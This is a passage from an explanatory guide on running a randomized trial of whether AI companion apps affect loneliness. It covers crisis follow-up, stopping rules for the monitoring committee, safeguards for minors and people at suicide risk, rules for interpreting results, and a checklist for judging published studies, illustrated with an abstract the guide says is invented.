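| Average time until a clinician tried to make contact | 11 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Share of people with alerts whom clinicians reached | 31% | 42% |

The system was fast, but clinicians never reached most of the people it flagged. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm.

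If 13% of the 8,000 people in the offer study screen positive, clinicians will have about 1,040 people to call, or about 26 a week if the study recruits 200 people a week. Sona's clinicians worked five days a week in the second phase, but people also talk to companions on weekends, so the plan funds weekend cover. It also collects each person's location and an emergency contact at the start so that clinicians can send help if needed.

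The researchers use alerts from conversations only to help people, not to compare the groups, because people without the app have no conversations to scan. For the comparison, both groups answer the same monthly questions about self-harm, hospital visits and worsening symptoms. Staff decide how serious each event was without knowing which group the person is in.

### When to stop

An independent committee reviews the results during the study and can recommend stopping it. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, strongly recommends such a committee when participants risk serious illness or death. The guidance doesn't cover most companion apps, but its reasoning still applies. Some people will have a crisis during any 12-week period, so a single case rarely shows whether the app was responsible.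 The committee can compare the number of crises in the two groups, but the researchers shouldn't see that comparison until the study ends.

The guidance also warns that a short trial may finish before a committee can act. Recruiting over 40 weeks avoids this, because the committee can review early participants' results before most people have joined.

Repeated checks create false alarms. If the committee looks five times and reacts to any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The researchers therefore set stricter thresholds in advance, but they don't have to treat harm and benefit alike. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a law firm's summary, notes that trials usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The plan uses these rules:

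- After any death or suicide attempt, the committee meets within two days, and recruitment pauses if the conversations may have contributed.
- If more people in the offer group get seriously worse, with a p-value below 0.02, recruitment stops and clinicians contact current users.
- If the app appears to help, the study stops early only for a p-value below 0.001.
- The study does not stop early just because no effect has appeared, since some harms may take months.

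Suppose 1,000 people in each group have finished their first month, and 90 in the offer group have got seriously worse, compared with 60 in the other group. The p-value is about 0.011, so recruitment stops. If the numbers were reversed, the study would continue.

### Minors and people at risk

The offer study excludes anyone under 18, because giving a companion to a 14-year-old who doesn't have one would expose them to a risk that nobody has measured well. Many teenagers already use companions, and once the adult results are available, the researchers could invite those teenagers to join a cohort or a pause study.

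Before a teenager and a parent agree to the study, both should know exactly what the researchers would tell the parent, such as a plan to self-harm, and what would stay private. Payments should be small enough that refusing is easy, and the committee should include a specialist in adolescent mental health. Requiring parental permission also limits what the study can show, because teenagers who hide a companion from their parents won't take part.

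Excluding every adult who has ever been suicidal would make the study easier to run but less useful, because some of the worst suspected harms involve such people. *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), encourages mental health researchers to ask about suicide even when it isn't their main subject. In this plan, people with a history of suicidal thoughts can join. Anyone in crisis gets help first and enters the study only if a clinician agrees. Following NIMH's advice, the consent form explains when staff would break confidentiality and says that taking part offers no protection against future suicidal behaviour.

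The end of the study needs a plan too. People in the offer group may have become attached to the app by week 12, so they keep free access for the rest of the year and get a month's notice before their access ends.

### What each result would mean

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers write down how they will interpret the offer study. They divide the difference between the groups, and both ends of its interval, by 0.5 to estimate the effect on people whose use the offer changed. With 4,000 people per group, the 95% interval for that effect will extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate.

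| Conclusion | Rule | Example, in SD of loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The whole interval is above 0, and it reaches 0.10 or more | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) |
| Benefit | The whole interval is below 0, and it reaches −0.10 or less | −0.14 (−0.21 to −0.07) |
| No meaningful effect | The whole interval is between −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 0 and reaches 0.10 or −0.10 | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |

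*Positive numbers mean more loneliness. The 95% interval makes "no meaningful effect" slightly harder to establish than the usual 90% interval would.*

The first example shows that the app does harm, but doesn't show that the harm reaches 0.10 SD. The last one is consistent with both no effect and a harm large enough to matter.

Under these rules, if the app has no effect, the study has only about a 60% chance of showing this and will otherwise usually be inconclusive. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,400 people per group. A company that hopes to show its product is harmless should pay for the larger study.

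The rules cover only average loneliness. If the app makes people less lonely on average but more of them attempt suicide, the researchers will report both results and won't call the app beneficial overall. They also decide in advance what to say if the studies disagree. For example, new users might be no lonelier after 12 weeks, while established users become less lonely after stopping. Both could be true if harm builds up slowly, and the researchers would look for signs of that first in the year-long cohort.

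### Questions to ask about a published study

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers compare the companion with? | There is no comparison group, or every group used a chatbot |
| Who took part? | The conclusion is about lonely teenagers, but the participants were paid adults |
| Who decided which people used it? | People chose for themselves, but the paper describes "effects" |
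| What did the researchers measure, and when? | "Wellbeing" means mood straight after a chat, or a question that only users can answer |
| How did they measure use? | One question asks people to remember their total time with AI |
| Did they register the main outcome and analysis in advance? | The headline result is one of many outcomes, and no plan is public |
| What happened to people who quit? | The analysis covers only those who finished, or one group lost many more people |
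| What did they adjust for? | They adjusted for something the companion may have changed, such as time with friends |
| How large is the effect, and how uncertain? | The paper gives only a p-value, or treats "not significant" as "no effect" |
| Did they look for harm? | The paper calls the product safe but reports no adverse events or only averages |
| Who controlled the data and publication? | The company chose the data or could block the paper |

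Here is an invented abstract to try them on:

> We surveyed 2,400 new users of an AI companion app at sign-up and eight weeks later. Among the 900 who completed both surveys, loneliness fell by 0.25 SD (p < 0.001). Daily users improved most. AI companions are a safe and effective way to reduce loneliness. The app's developer funded the study and provided the usage data.

The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. People may install a companion when they are unusually lonely, and many would have felt better eight weeks later anyway. The tiny p-value shows only that the fall was probably not due to chance.

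The 1,500 people who didn't return are nearly as big a problem. If their loneliness rose by 0.15 SD, the average change among all 2,400 would be

(900 × (−0.25) + 1,500 × 0.15) ÷ 2,400 = 0

The result for daily users doesn't help show the app's effect, because they chose how often to use it. Nothing in the abstract supports the word "safe". Even if the researchers had looked for serious harm and found none among the 900, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 300. Readers would also want to know whether the developer could have stopped publication.

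The logs are a strength, and the abstract supports the narrower claim that people who stayed for eight weeks were less lonely at the end than when they signed up. To find out whether the app was the reason, the developer could have offered it to a random half of the people who wanted it and surveyed everyone in both halves.
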